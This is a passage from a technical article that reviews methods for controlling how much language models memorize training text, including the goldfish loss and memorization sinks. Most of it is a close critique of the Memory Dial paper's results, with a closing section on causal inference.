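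After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model had a ROUGE-L above 0.95 on most sequences. The goldfish models stayed below 0.4, although their scores still tended to rise with model size and number of exposures. These scores are for 500-token suffixes. Dropping 2% of tokens removes ten from a suffix of that length on average, but a 50-token suffix, the usual length in extraction studies, has a 36% chance of losing none. Many short passages may therefore remain extractable even when long ones are not.

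The results on model quality were mixed. In the table, lower perplexity is better and the other columns are accuracy in percent.

| Model | Wikitext perplexity | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B ordinary | 18.71 | 40.43 | 68.10 | 33.36 |
| 1B goldfish | 18.96 | 40.44 | 67.68 | 32.08 |
| 3B ordinary | 15.42 | 46.13 | 73.65 | 38.40 |
| 3B goldfish | 15.01 | 46.01 | 71.84 | 36.52 |
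| 8B ordinary | 13.15 | 49.74 | 75.97 | 42.24 |
| 8B goldfish | 12.44 | 50.29 | 76.89 | 43.00 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the goldfish loss can improve a model as well as reduce its memorization. The 8-billion-parameter pair fits this, but the 3-billion-parameter goldfish model was worse on both sets of science questions, and each kind was run only once. The table is stronger evidence that dropping 2% of tokens does little harm than that it helps.

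Changing the loss may harm performance more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared several remedies. The goldfish loss reduced memorization to 6.05% on average but lowered performance by 5.18%. A penalty on memorized word sequences did slightly better, reducing memorization to 5.45% and lowering performance by 4.95%.

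Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, tested much larger models by continuing to train released versions of Llama on Wikipedia articles. After six passes with the ordinary loss, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the last 50 tokens of 67% of the articles. With the goldfish loss at *k* = 2, the rate was close to that for articles left out of the extra training. Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce over 10% of those left-out articles before the experiment began, and its memorization rose slightly even with the goldfish loss. The researchers think it had learned the dropped tokens during its original training, which included Wikipedia, and dropping tokens in later training can't remove what a model already knows.

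### A full-scale model without a twin

A Swiss public project used a variant of the goldfish loss throughout pretraining for open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models reproduced very little of their training text word for word, even after 128 exposures, and still performed well on other tasks.

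Hernández-Cano and colleagues credit the goldfish loss with suppressing recall, but the project released no matching model trained with the ordinary loss. Apertus also trained on about 180 times as many tokens as the models of Xu and colleagues, so the same 128 exposures made up a much smaller share of its training data. Some of the low recall might therefore have occurred without the goldfish loss. Singh and colleagues provide better evidence about the loss's effect at 70 billion parameters because they trained with both losses, though their extra training lasted only 100 steps.

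### Memorization sinks

The goldfish loss is meant to stop a model from memorizing whole passages. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) instead lets the model memorize them, but in neurons that the developer can delete after training.

Ghosal and colleagues first asked why memorized text is hard to delete from an ordinary model. They trained a 344-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and repeated 100 stories 128 times. They tried two published methods for finding and removing the neurons responsible for a memorized text. Removing the repeated stories harmed the model's predictions on new stories more than removing repeated strings of random tokens did. They conclude that a model memorizes natural text partly with the same neurons it uses for language in general. They also prove, for a simple linear network and under strong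 assumptions, that training favours this overlap.

The overlap may not always prevent clean removal. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing certain attention heads (components that draw on earlier tokens) roughly halved the model's confidence on memorized sequences and barely changed it on others. It describes its evidence about the mechanism as correlational. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* also reports removing memorization from finished Pythia models by changing a small set of influential parameters.

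Ghosal and colleagues tried to prevent the overlap by letting repeated texts update only a set of memorization neurons and all other texts update only the remaining, general neurons. The resulting model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary one because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorization neurons made its predictions even worse, because those neurons had been active throughout training and the general neurons had adapted to their presence.

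Memorization sinks let every text update the general neurons. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the researchers' main small-scale setup would have 700 general neurons, which are always active, and 300 sinks. Each text has an identity number that determines which 90 sinks switch on whenever the text comes up, while the other 210 stay off. Two different texts have about 27 sinks in common. After training, the developer deletes all 300 sinks.

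The method relies on the shared neurons forgetting the details of individual texts. Training keeps reinforcing patterns that apply to many texts, such as grammar, in these neurons, while details of one text fade as the model trains on others. Those details fade more slowly in the text's sinks, which are off for 70% of the other texts. When the text returns, its sinks already predict much of it, so the loss is low and training changes the shared neurons less.

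Ghosal and colleagues derive bounds for a simplified network in which only one layer of weights changes. Let *r* be the number of times the text appears, *N* the total number of training steps, γ the learning rate and ε the similarity between the activations of different texts. The scores that the two groups of neurons give to the text's correct next token satisfy

$$\text{score}_{\text{shared}} \le \gamma r(1-c_{\min}) - \gamma(N-r)\,\varepsilon\,c_{\min}$$

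$$\text{score}_{\text{sinks}} \ge \gamma r(1-c_{\max}) - \gamma(N-r)\,p\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}$$

where $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest probabilities that the model can give a token. In each line, the first term is what the neurons learn from the text and the second is what they forget during the other steps. Only the sinks' forgetting includes the factor *p*, the fraction of other texts that switch them on, which is 0.3 in the example. If *p* is too high, the advantage disappears. In the small-scale tests, 0.3 worked well and 0.7 did not.

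### How much the sinks isolate

On TinyStories, an ordinary model had almost no loss on the repeated stories. In the model with sinks, deleting them raised its loss on these stories to about two-thirds that of a model that had not memorized the stories. Its loss on new stories was still about the same as the ordinary model's, and lower than that of a model trained without the repeated stories. The model had therefore learned something general from the repetition, which it would not have learned if the stories had been removed from the corpus.

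The larger test used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text. Ghosal and colleagues added 5,000 TinyStories and compared three models at each size: an ordinary model trained on repeated stories, an ordinary model trained on each story once, and a model with sinks trained on repeated stories. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. On new stories, the model with sinks did at least as well as the model trained on each story once.

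Much of the memorization can therefore remain in the shared neurons. The comparison also slightly favours the sinks, because the researchers tried several pool sizes and activation rates for them but kept the ordinary models' settings fixed. They did not test whether stronger attacks could still extract the stories.

With sinks, a researcher could in principle compare one trained network with its memorized details switched on and off. The identity of a corpus text determines which sinks to switch on. A new reasoning question has no such identity, so it has no obvious "on" setting, and deleting the whole pool of sinks might also remove some general ability. Ghosal and colleagues measured loss and did not try to estimate how memorization affects other behaviour.

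### Inconsistent identities

The method depends on copies of a text having the same identity. When the researchers randomly gave a repeated story the wrong identity in 10% of its appearances, the sinks still isolated it, but at 50% they were much less effective. With 128 copies, about 64 would then switch on the wrong sinks. Only the shared neurons are sure to be active for every copy, so they probably store more of the memorized text. The failure also suggests that the benefit comes from matching sinks to texts, and not just from switching off neurons during training, since the network switches off just as many when the identities are wrong.

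In the larger experiments, a text's identity was a hash of all its tokens, so changing one token would give it an unrelated identity. Liu and colleagues found genealogy pages that were almost identical apart from the family name, and each of these would activate different sinks. The wording they share would then build up in the shared neurons, as if it were general knowledge. The goldfish loss handles such pages better because it masks the same tokens in each copy again once *h* unchanged tokens have passed. Ghosal and colleagues say that using sinks on a real corpus would require an efficient way to group duplicated texts under one identity.

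## Memory Dial: one parameter that raises memorization pressure

Memory Dial uses a loss intended to make a model memorize more, whereas the goldfish loss and memorization sinks limit what a model can reproduce. Zhang and Emami released it in April 2026 and published it that July in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The models in each of their matched families differ in one number, α, which ranges from 0 to 1.

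Zhang and Emami say in the conference abstract that they control memorization itself, but the preprint's term, "memorization pressure", is more accurate because α sets only the loss.

### A loss computed at two temperatures

Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If token *i* has logit $z_i$, its probability is

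$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where τ is the temperature. Ordinary training uses τ = 1. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between logits, so the leading token gets more of the probability. Memory Dial computes the loss on each token twice, at τ = 1 and at τ = 0.1, and takes a weighted average:

$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharpened}}$$

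With α at 0 this is ordinary training, and with α at 1 only the sharpened loss remains.

Suppose only two tokens are possible after "The old ferry left the", and the model gives "harbour" a logit of 1.0 and "port" 0.5. At the ordinary temperature, "harbour" has a probability of 62%. At 0.1, it has 99.3%. The losses then depend on which word actually comes next:

| Actual next word | Standard loss | Sharpened loss | Combined loss at α = 0.6 |
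|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 0.47 | 0.007 | 0.19 |
| port | 0.97 | 5.01 | 3.39 |

The sharpened loss is close to zero when the model gives the correct token the highest probability, even by a small margin, and very large when it doesn't. Computing this loss adds almost nothing to training time, and run times differed by no more than 2% across the values of α.

### Fifty questions per benchmark

Zhang and Emami used six models: DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters), GPT-2 Small (124 million), TinyLlama (1.1 billion) and three models that they list as OPT-250M, OPT-13B and OPT-27B. OPT is a family of open models from Meta. They trained each model at α = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with three random seeds per value.

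The five main benchmarks were ARC and OpenBookQA (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and COPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect). From each benchmark, the researchers added 50 questions with their correct answers to the training data (the seen examples) and held out 950 (the unseen examples).

Each run lasted only 449 updates. One data loader supplied ordinary text and another the inserted questions, both in batches of eight, and the probability of sampling from the second was 0.75. If three-quarters of the updates added a batch of questions to the ordinary batch, a run used about 2,700 inserted items and 3,600 ordinary sequences. Each question would come up about 54 times if a run covered one benchmark, or 11 times if it covered all five. Inserted items would make up about 43% of the training sequences, but a smaller share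 of the tokens because questions are short. If 0.75 is instead the share of all batches that came from the second loader, inserted items would make up 75% of the sequences. On either reading, the share of inserted text is far higher than in Hubble, where it never exceeded 0.08% of the tokens.

The ordinary text came from a pool of 10 to 20 billion tokens of web pages, books and encyclopedia articles, but a single run used very little of it. Its 3,600 sequences would total only 3.7 million tokens even if each were 1,024 tokens long, GPT-2's maximum. Zhang and Emami started the two largest models from released parameters and trained the smaller ones either from scratch or from existing parameters. The GPT-2 Small results almost certainly come from a model that started with existing parameters. Its final loss on unseen questions was about 2.6, a perplexity of about 13, and a model starting from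 random parameters could not get near that on so little text.

A released model's original training data may have included benchmark questions. Zhang and Emami reply, for the large models, that this earlier exposure is the same at every value of α. It therefore cannot by itself explain a trend across α, but some of the questions treated as unseen may not have been new to the model.

Starting from existing models also reduces the compute needed. The reported times per run imply roughly 770 to 1,030 Nvidia H100 GPU hours for the main families, although Zhang and Emami put their total at a few hundred. Either figure is a tiny fraction of the compute used for Hubble.

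### Seen accuracy rises and unseen accuracy barely moves

Zhang and Emami computed the slope of seen accuracy against α for each model on each benchmark. A slope of 0.20 means that accuracy rises by 20 percentage points as α goes from 0 to 1. All 30 slopes were positive, ranging from about 0.03 to 0.38.

The smallest slope, 0.033, amounts to 1.65 extra correct answers on 50 questions, and the largest amounts to about 19. A small slope is not convincing on its own, but all 30 slopes are positive. If α had no effect and the slopes were independent, this would happen about once in a billion tries. The slopes are not fully independent, because all the models answered the same questions, but chance is still a poor explanation for the direction of the trend.

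Accuracy on unseen questions hardly changed between α = 0 and α = 1. The largest change in any of the 30 combinations was 0.7 points. Accuracy fell in 22 of them, including all five for DistilGPT2, but the drops were too small to matter with 950 questions.

A flat benchmark score is informative only if a change in the model's ability could have moved it. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) found in *OPT* that OPT and GPT-3 models scored about as well on BoolQ as a system that always gives the more common answer. A model could therefore get worse at reading the passages without its BoolQ score falling.

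A separate test on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, gives seen and unseen accuracy side by side for GPT-2 Small:

| α | Seen | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 63.2% | 0.3 points |
| 0.3 | 69.1% | 64.4% | 4.7 points |
| 0.6 | 73.2% | 64.8% | 8.4 points |

Seen accuracy rose by 9.7 points and unseen accuracy by 1.6, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 8.1 points, or about four questions out of 50.

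The first row shows that with ordinary training (α = 0), dozens of repetitions gave the seen questions an advantage of only 0.3 points. This is surprising because in Hubble, 16 copies of an MMLU question raised accuracy by about 21 points. Memory Dial's short runs and low learning rate may explain the difference, but they also make α = 0 an unusual baseline, at which repetition has almost no effect on answers.

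The loss on the correct text is a more sensitive measure and shows the same separation. For GPT-2 Small, loss on seen examples fell from 2.41 at α = 0 to 1.74 at α = 1, while loss on unseen examples stayed between 2.56 and 2.58. These figures are the best evidence that the sharpened loss increased memorization of the inserted text.

Zhang and Emami found a similar pattern on COPA questions translated into Turkish and Chinese. Between α = 0 and α = 0.6, seen accuracy rose from 55.8% to 63.4% in Turkish and from 56.4% to 64.1% in Chinese, while unseen accuracy rose by 0.8 points in each. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.4% to 41.7%. The researchers attribute this gain to better recall of facts in the training data rather than better reasoning.

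### When the effect appears

The losses on seen examples began to diverge at about step 200 of 449, which Zhang and Emami take as the point where memorization emerges. But warm-up also ended at step 200. During warm-up, the learning rate climbs steadily from zero to its maximum, so all the earlier updates were small. The timing of the divergence may reflect the learning-rate schedule more than memorization.

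A longer run supports this suspicion. When GPT-2 Small was trained on ARC for 2,000 steps with the other settings unchanged, the models separated early. If the warm-up still lasted 200 steps, it took up 10% of that run instead of 45%. The separation lasted until the end, so it is not just a result of stopping after 449 steps.

### Less varied output

To measure variety, the researchers gave GPT-2 Small eight prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and sampled ten continuations of each. They compared every pair of continuations by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens the two share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, "the city of Paris" and "the river of Paris" share three of their five distinct tokens, so their similarity is 0.6. The average similarity rose steadily from 0.372 at α = 0 to 0.528 at α = 1.

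In the printed examples, the model at α = 0 gave three different continuations of the prompt about France, all wrong. In one, it called the city the capital of the United States as well. At α = 0.4, two of the three continuations were just "Paris." Less variety can therefore mean that the model gives the right answer more consistently.

With greedy decoding, the model at α = 1 also finished Oscar Wilde's line "We are all in the gutter, but" correctly, while at α = 0 it produced nonsense. These examples don't show where the model learned the text. Wilde's line may have been in GPT-2's original training data, in which case raising α would have made an old memory easier to retrieve without storing a new one.

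### Which predictions the sharpened loss changes most

Zhang and Emami attribute the effect to the sharpened loss most strongly reinforcing predictions the model is already confident about. We can test this explanation with the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss pulls on the logits during an update.

Take the case of two possible tokens again, and let *m* be the logit of the correct token minus the logit of the other. The pull towards a larger *m* is

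$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/\tau}}\right)$$

The part in brackets is the probability that the model gives to the wrong token at temperature τ. With τ = 1 and *m* = 0, the model is undecided and the pull is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. With τ = 0.1 it is 10 × 0.5 = 5. The other cases work in the same way:

| Correct token's lead, *m* | Standard pull | Sharpened pull | Sharpened ÷ standard |
|---|---|---|---|
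| 0.5 (model slightly right) | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| −0.5 (model slightly wrong) | 0.62 | 9.9 | 16 |

The sharpened loss has its largest gradient where the model is wrong and almost no gradient once the model is right. Its gradient equals that of the ordinary loss when the correct token leads by about 0.31 in logits, which corresponds to an ordinary probability of 58%. Above that, the sharpened loss reinforces a correct prediction less than ordinary training does, which is the opposite of the researchers' explanation.

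Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, reached the same conclusion about image classifiers. Their gradient analysis shows that a low training temperature concentrates learning on misclassified examples and on the classes a model confuses, while a high temperature spreads it more evenly.

They also trained networks at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and tested them all at the ordinary temperature. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 90.05% accuracy at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 94.26% at 1 and 95.41% at 10. Training at temperatures around 0.1 also carried a substantial risk of not converging. A network already trained on a larger set of images was much less sensitive to temperature, reaching 98.45% at 0.1 and 98.29% at 1. Memory Dial also mostly continues from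 trained models, so its flat accuracy on unseen examples is less surprising than it would be in a model trained from scratch.

A loss that concentrates on errors could still increase memorization. A wrong prediction in ordinary text gets one strong correction before the next batch brings different text with different errors, while a wrong prediction in an inserted question recurs dozens of times and the corrections add up. The sharpened loss applies equally to all text, so any selective effect on the inserted questions must come from their repetition.

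The strength of the effect is harder to explain. Zhang and Emami repeated the ARC-Easy test with other values of τ. At α = 0.6, the gap between seen and unseen accuracy was 6.9 points for τ = 0.05, 8.4 for 0.1, 7.6 for 0.2 and 6.4 for 0.5. Setting τ to 0.5 sharpens the loss only mildly. The combined loss then pulls about 2.4 times as hard on a slightly wrong token as on a slightly right one, compared with 1.6 times in ordinary training and about 32 times with τ at 0.1. Yet the accuracy gap at τ = 0.5 was still about three-quarters of the gap at 0.1.

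### Sharper training should give flatter output

The lower variety at high α also conflicts with what the loss should do. Suppose that the true probability of token *i* in some context is $q_i$. The sharpened loss is lowest when the model's probabilities at temperature 0.1 match the true ones. At the ordinary temperature, the same logits then give

$$p_i \propto q_i^{\,0.1}$$

If one word is right 90% of the time and another 10%, a fully trained model at α = 1 would give them ordinary probabilities of about 55% and 45%, so text sampled from it should be more varied.

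Dabre and Fujita (2020), in *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models*, tested the opposite case. They trained translation models at temperatures from 1.2 to 10 and removed the temperature when translating. The ordinary distributions became sharper, as expected from the formula when the exponent is above 1. For Vietnamese to English, greedy decoding and beam search also produced much more similar translations. Their similarity on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap between texts, rose from 53.4 with training at the ordinary temperature to 86.7 with training at a temperature of 5.

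Dabre and Fujita used high training temperatures to prevent overfitting when little training data is available, and translation quality improved by up to 3.9 BLEU points. This gives Memory Dial some indirect support, because if a high training temperature reduces overfitting, a low one might increase memorization. But by the same reasoning, a low temperature should also flatten the model's ordinary output, and they did not test temperatures below 1.

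The conflict remains even if training starts from an already trained model. A model that correctly gives two words 90% and 10% has logits about 2.2 apart. At τ = 0.1 that gap becomes 22, so whenever the less likely word comes next, the sharpened loss is about 22 instead of 2.3. The obvious way to reduce such losses is to bring the logits closer together, which flattens the ordinary output. The standard term counteracts this when α is below 1, but nothing does at α = 1. Yet Zhang and Emami report their least varied output there, with unchanged loss on unseen examples. A plot of the ordinary output's entropy (its average uncertainty) at each value of α, like Dabre and Fujita's, would show whether the output flattened.

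### Do larger models respond more?

The average slope across the five benchmarks was 0.097 for DistilGPT2, the smallest model, and 0.206 for OPT-27B, the largest. Zhang and Emami conclude that control over memorization increases with a model's capacity.

It is unclear which model OPT-27B was. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the OPT family, list models with 125 million, 350 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion, 30 billion, 66 billion and 175 billion parameters. None has 27 billion or 250 million. If "27B" is a misprint for 2.7B, the steepest average slope belongs to a model about a fifth the size of OPT-13B, which would weaken the claim about size. However, the reported training times are 12 to 15 hours per run for OPT-27B and 6 to 8 for OPT-13B, which would fit the 30-billion-parameter model better.

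Even with the sizes settled, the comparison would not isolate size. The six models come from different families, with different designs and original training data. They also shared a learning rate of 0.00005, which did not treat them equally. According to the OPT paper, the peak rate in pretraining was 0.0003 for the 350-million-parameter model and 0.0001 for the 13- and 30-billion-parameter ones. The new rate was therefore a sixth of the old peak for the smaller model and half of it for the larger ones. Relative to their pretraining peaks, the larger models had a rate three times as high as the smaller model's, and the larger updates could produce steeper slopes whatever the model's capacity. This is a serious possibility, because a change of learning rate reversed the ranking of model sizes in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

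### Common words and single exposures

Zhang and Emami also conclude that models memorize frequent sequences more easily than rare ones. To test this, they took passages from the ordinary training text, with no inserted questions, and divided them into three equal groups by frequency. They gave GPT-2 Small 32 tokens of each passage and computed the total NLL of the next 16 tokens.

| Group | α = 0 | α = 0.8 | Fall |
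|---|---|---|---|
| High frequency | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Middle | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
| Rare | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

The rare group has the highest NLL, as the researchers expected, but the middle group has a lower NLL than the high-frequency group at both values of α. Although these differences are only 0.51 and 0.63, seed noise is unlikely to explain them because the standard deviations over the three seeds are at most 0.17. The results don't match the order the researchers describe, in which high-frequency text is always ahead.

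The researchers ranked each passage by the average frequency of its individual tokens, whereas in Hubble and the studies of duplicated text, frequency means the number of copies of the whole passage. A passage that occurs once can therefore count as high-frequency if it consists of common words. Such a passage is easier to predict even if the model has never seen it.

The rare group had the largest fall. This is consistent with the gradient being strongest on tokens the model predicts badly, and it counts against an explanation based on confidence.

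Another test measured NLL on passages that occur exactly once in the corpus. It fell from 3.42 at α = 0 to 3.18 at α = 0.3 and 2.94 at α = 0.6. Zhang and Emami describe this effect as smaller than the effect on repeated examples. These values look like averages per token, since a total of 3.42 over a whole suffix would mean almost perfect prediction. If so, the fall of 0.48 is slightly larger than the 0.42 fall in loss on the inserted questions (from 2.41 to 1.99) over the same range of α.

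It would be surprising if one exposure had as much effect as dozens. Neither test of ordinary text includes held-out passages, so the lower NLL could reflect better prediction of web text in general. The results on unseen questions don't rule this out, because benchmark questions are a different kind of text. A run also uses only a tiny part of the 10 to 20 billion tokens in the pool. If the researchers drew the single-occurrence passages from the whole pool, the model probably never trained on most of them. Testing a few hundred held-out passages from the same sources would have distinguished memorization from better general prediction with little extra work.

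### Pressure above a baseline

Zhang and Emami acknowledge several limits. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests in English. They inserted questions so they would know exactly which ones the model had seen, and large-scale training on natural text remains largely unstudied. Accuracy, loss and truthfulness are each an indirect and incomplete sign of memorization. They also did not test every combination of α and τ.

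The most important caveat is that α only adds memorization pressure above a baseline. A model trained at α = 0 still memorizes whatever ordinary training makes it memorize, including text it saw before the experiment began. Because no model in the family is free of memorization, comparing them can show the effect of added pressure but not the total effect of memorization. The goldfish loss covers part of the range below this baseline.

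The Memory Dial paper says it does not claim to separate memorization cleanly from a model's other abilities. Elsewhere, however, it argues that stable accuracy on unseen examples lets researchers attribute differences across values of α specifically to memorization. The caveat is safer, because changing the loss can affect behaviour in other ways.

### Results that conflict with one another

The most serious conflict concerns α = 1, where the standard term disappears from Memory Dial's loss and leaves exactly the loss of a simpler method that trains at a single low temperature. Yet Zhang and Emami report that the two methods behave differently in kind. With the simpler method at a temperature of 0.1, GPT-2 Small scored 67.4% on seen ARC-Easy questions and 62.0% on unseen ones.

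Training at α = 1 and training at the single temperature should therefore give the same results. If they do, seen accuracy on ARC-Easy rises from 63.5% at α = 0 to 69.1% at 0.3 and 73.2% at 0.6, then drops to 67.4% at 1, which would contradict the steady rise up to α = 1 that the researchers report for ARC. If seen accuracy does keep rising, the single-temperature runs must have differed in some other way, and the comparison doesn't show that mixing the two losses matters. The ARC-Easy test of different temperatures stopped at α = 0.6, so it doesn't show whether accuracy rises or drops after that.

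The baseline scores disagree too. GPT-2 Small's accuracy on unseen ARC questions at α = 0 is 45.8% in the main table, which covers all six models, and 63.2% in the temperature test. The main table may include questions from the harder part of ARC, which would explain its lower figure. That wouldn't explain the gap on OpenBookQA, where unseen accuracy at α = 0 is 58.7% in one test but at most 48.6% for any model in the main table. A different way of scoring answers could explain both gaps. Differences within one table would then still be valid, but combining numbers from different tables would be unsafe.

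Zhang and Emami describe the OpenBookQA test as one without inserted questions, yet they report separate results for seen and unseen questions. Seen accuracy rose from 59.1% to 67.0% between α = 0 and α = 0.6, while unseen accuracy rose from 58.7% to 59.5%. If no questions went into training, it is unclear what made some of them "seen" or why their accuracy rose more.

Memory Dial also presents a shrinking perplexity gap as independent confirmation. The gap is perplexity on unseen examples minus perplexity on seen ones, measured on SWAG, a benchmark about how a described scene continues. It fell from 5.70 at α = 0 to 0.58 at α = 1, which the paper interprets as stronger memorization. But memorization should widen the gap, because it lowers perplexity on the seen examples and leaves perplexity on the unseen ones unchanged.

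For GPT-2 Small, the perplexity gap calculated from the paper's reported losses grows as expected, from about 2.1 at α = 0 (losses of 2.58 and 2.41) to about 7.2 at α = 1 (losses of 2.56 and 1.74). The SWAG figures therefore count against the main result, unless the researchers swapped the labels or something about SWAG differed. The SWAG gap also rises from 2.85 at α = 0.7 to 3.43 at α = 0.8, although the paper claims that it falls steadily.

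Some of the accuracies do not fit the stated number of questions. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with their paper, Zhang and Emami (2026) state that all results are means and standard deviations over three seeds. Three runs on 50 questions give 150 answers, so an average accuracy must be a multiple of two-thirds of a point, such as 63.3%, 64.0% or 64.7%. Only one of the 12 seen accuracies in the temperature test, 63.3%, is such a multiple, while 63.5%, 69.1% and 73.2%, for example, are not. The table for that test also gives no standard deviations. The researchers may have used more questions or more seeds for it than elsewhere.

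The model is also almost equally accurate on the seen and unseen questions at α = 0, where α has no effect. The accuracies differ by 0.3 points on ARC-Easy, 0.4 on OpenBookQA, 0.2 in Turkish and 0.3 in Chinese. At this level of accuracy, fifty questions drawn at random would typically differ from the rest by about seven points, even without any training on them. Such small differences in all four cases are very unlikely unless the researchers chose the two sets to be equally difficult.

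No published reply or correction has resolved these conflicts. The fall in loss on seen examples and the 30 positive slopes still suggest that the sharpened loss makes models memorize repeated questions more, but the size of the effect, its shape near α = 1 and its dependence on model size are uncertain. Rerunning GPT-2 Small on ARC-Easy at all six values of α, along with a single-temperature run scored in the same way, would resolve the conflict over α = 1. At one to two hours per run, this would take less than two days on one GPU.

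## When a difference between matched models can be put down to memorization

Suppose a rerun of Memory Dial resolved every conflict in its figures, and the model at α = 1 still gave less varied answers than the model at α = 0. With enough repeated runs to rule out chance, the difference could be attributed to the change of loss, but not yet to memorization. The sharpened loss also changes how fast the model learns and how confident its predictions are, and either could make the answers less varied even if the model stored no extra text.

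Matching the models is enough to establish an effect of pressure. Attributing that effect to memorization also requires that the pressure changed behaviour only by changing what the model stored. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) warns about the same problem in experiments on AI-mediated conversations. A researcher may assign people to an "uncivil" condition and report the effect of uncivil messages, although the assignment alone does not determine which messages people see.

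### The intended route and the side routes

In the intended chain, raising the pressure makes the model memorize more, which changes its behaviour. A side route is any other path from the pressure to the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of an inert drug whose recipients recover more often because of a placebo effect. Giving patients the drug causes recovery even though the drug itself has no effect. One of the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for a proper intervention excludes such cases by requiring that the intervention not affect the outcome through a route that bypasses the variable under study.

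Statisticians face the same problem when they can only encourage people to take a treatment. In a well-known flu study, researchers sent reminder letters to a random group of doctors to encourage vaccination. If those doctors' patients then went to hospital less often, the letters caused the improvement. Crediting the vaccine requires a further assumption, that the letters did not also lead doctors to protect their patients in some other way. This is the exclusion restriction, which Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, expressed in terms of the outcomes each person would have under different conditions. If *Y*(*z*, *x*) is a patient's outcome with letter status *z* and vaccination status *x*, the restriction is

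$$Y(0, x) = Y(1, x)$$

Once vaccination status is fixed, the letter makes no difference to the outcome. In a memorization experiment, *z* is the pressure to memorize, *x* is what the model has stored and *Y* is its behaviour. Researchers cannot set memorization directly, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of causal inference, suggests such encouragement designs for intermediate variables of this kind.

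If the restriction holds, dividing the change in behaviour by the change in memorization gives the effect of memorization. Suppose pressure raises the share of inserted passages that a model can reproduce by 30 percentage points and lowers its accuracy on new problems by 3 points. Each 10 points of extra memorization then seems to lower accuracy by 1 point. If side routes caused 2 of the 3 points, the true effect is a third of that. The error is larger when the pressure barely affects memorization. If the reproducible share had risen by only 5 points, the same 2 points from side routes would have added 4 points to the estimated drop in accuracy for each 10 points of memorization.

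An intervention that changes more than its target is called "fat-handed". In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines require an intervention to act directly on only one variable, and note that their results do not hold in general for fat-handed interventions. They distinguish hard interventions, which set a variable regardless of its other causes, from soft ones, which influence it but leave those causes in place. Giving people an extra $10,000 a year is soft, because their income still depends on their education. Memorization pressure is also soft, because repetition still affects what the model stores.

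Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both fat-handed (they change several variables at once) and soft (they influence the target variable without fully controlling it), and that researchers have no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from them. Memorization pressure has both features, but Eronen's pessimism goes too far here, because an experimenter can copy a model and repeat the experiment with one unintended causal path blocked, which a psychologist cannot do with a person.

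Memorization may also be too broad a variable to have one effect. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* makes this point about total cholesterol. Raising it protects against heart disease if the increase is in HDL, but promotes the disease if the increase is in LDL. Similarly, two models could memorize the same number of tokens with opposite results. A memorized fact may help a model answer a new question, while memorizing WinoGrande answers made Hubble models worse at the partner questions. An experimenter should therefore specify which texts the pressure made the model memorize.

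### Training temperature changes the speed of learning

Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020), in *Temperature check*, worked out how the training temperature affects learning in classifiers. They write β for 1/τ, so Memory Dial's τ of 0.1 corresponds to β = 10. The loss depends on the scaled logits, which are the model's own logits multiplied by β. A higher β has two effects on learning. For a given error in the predicted probabilities, it makes the gradient β times as large, and it makes any resulting change in the model's logits count β times as much in the loss. With a learning rate of η, early learning therefore proceeds at an effective rate of

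$$\tilde{\eta} = \eta\beta^2$$

At τ = 0.1, this is 100 times the stated rate. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) finds the same β² factor in a simpler model at high temperatures.

The factor is probably closer to 10 in Memory Dial. Zhang and Emami used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. If all gradients become ten times larger, the updates stay about the same size, which removes one of the two factors of β. They also scaled down any gradient whose overall size exceeded 1. Sharpened gradients probably exceeded this limit more often, which would change how much each batch contributes.

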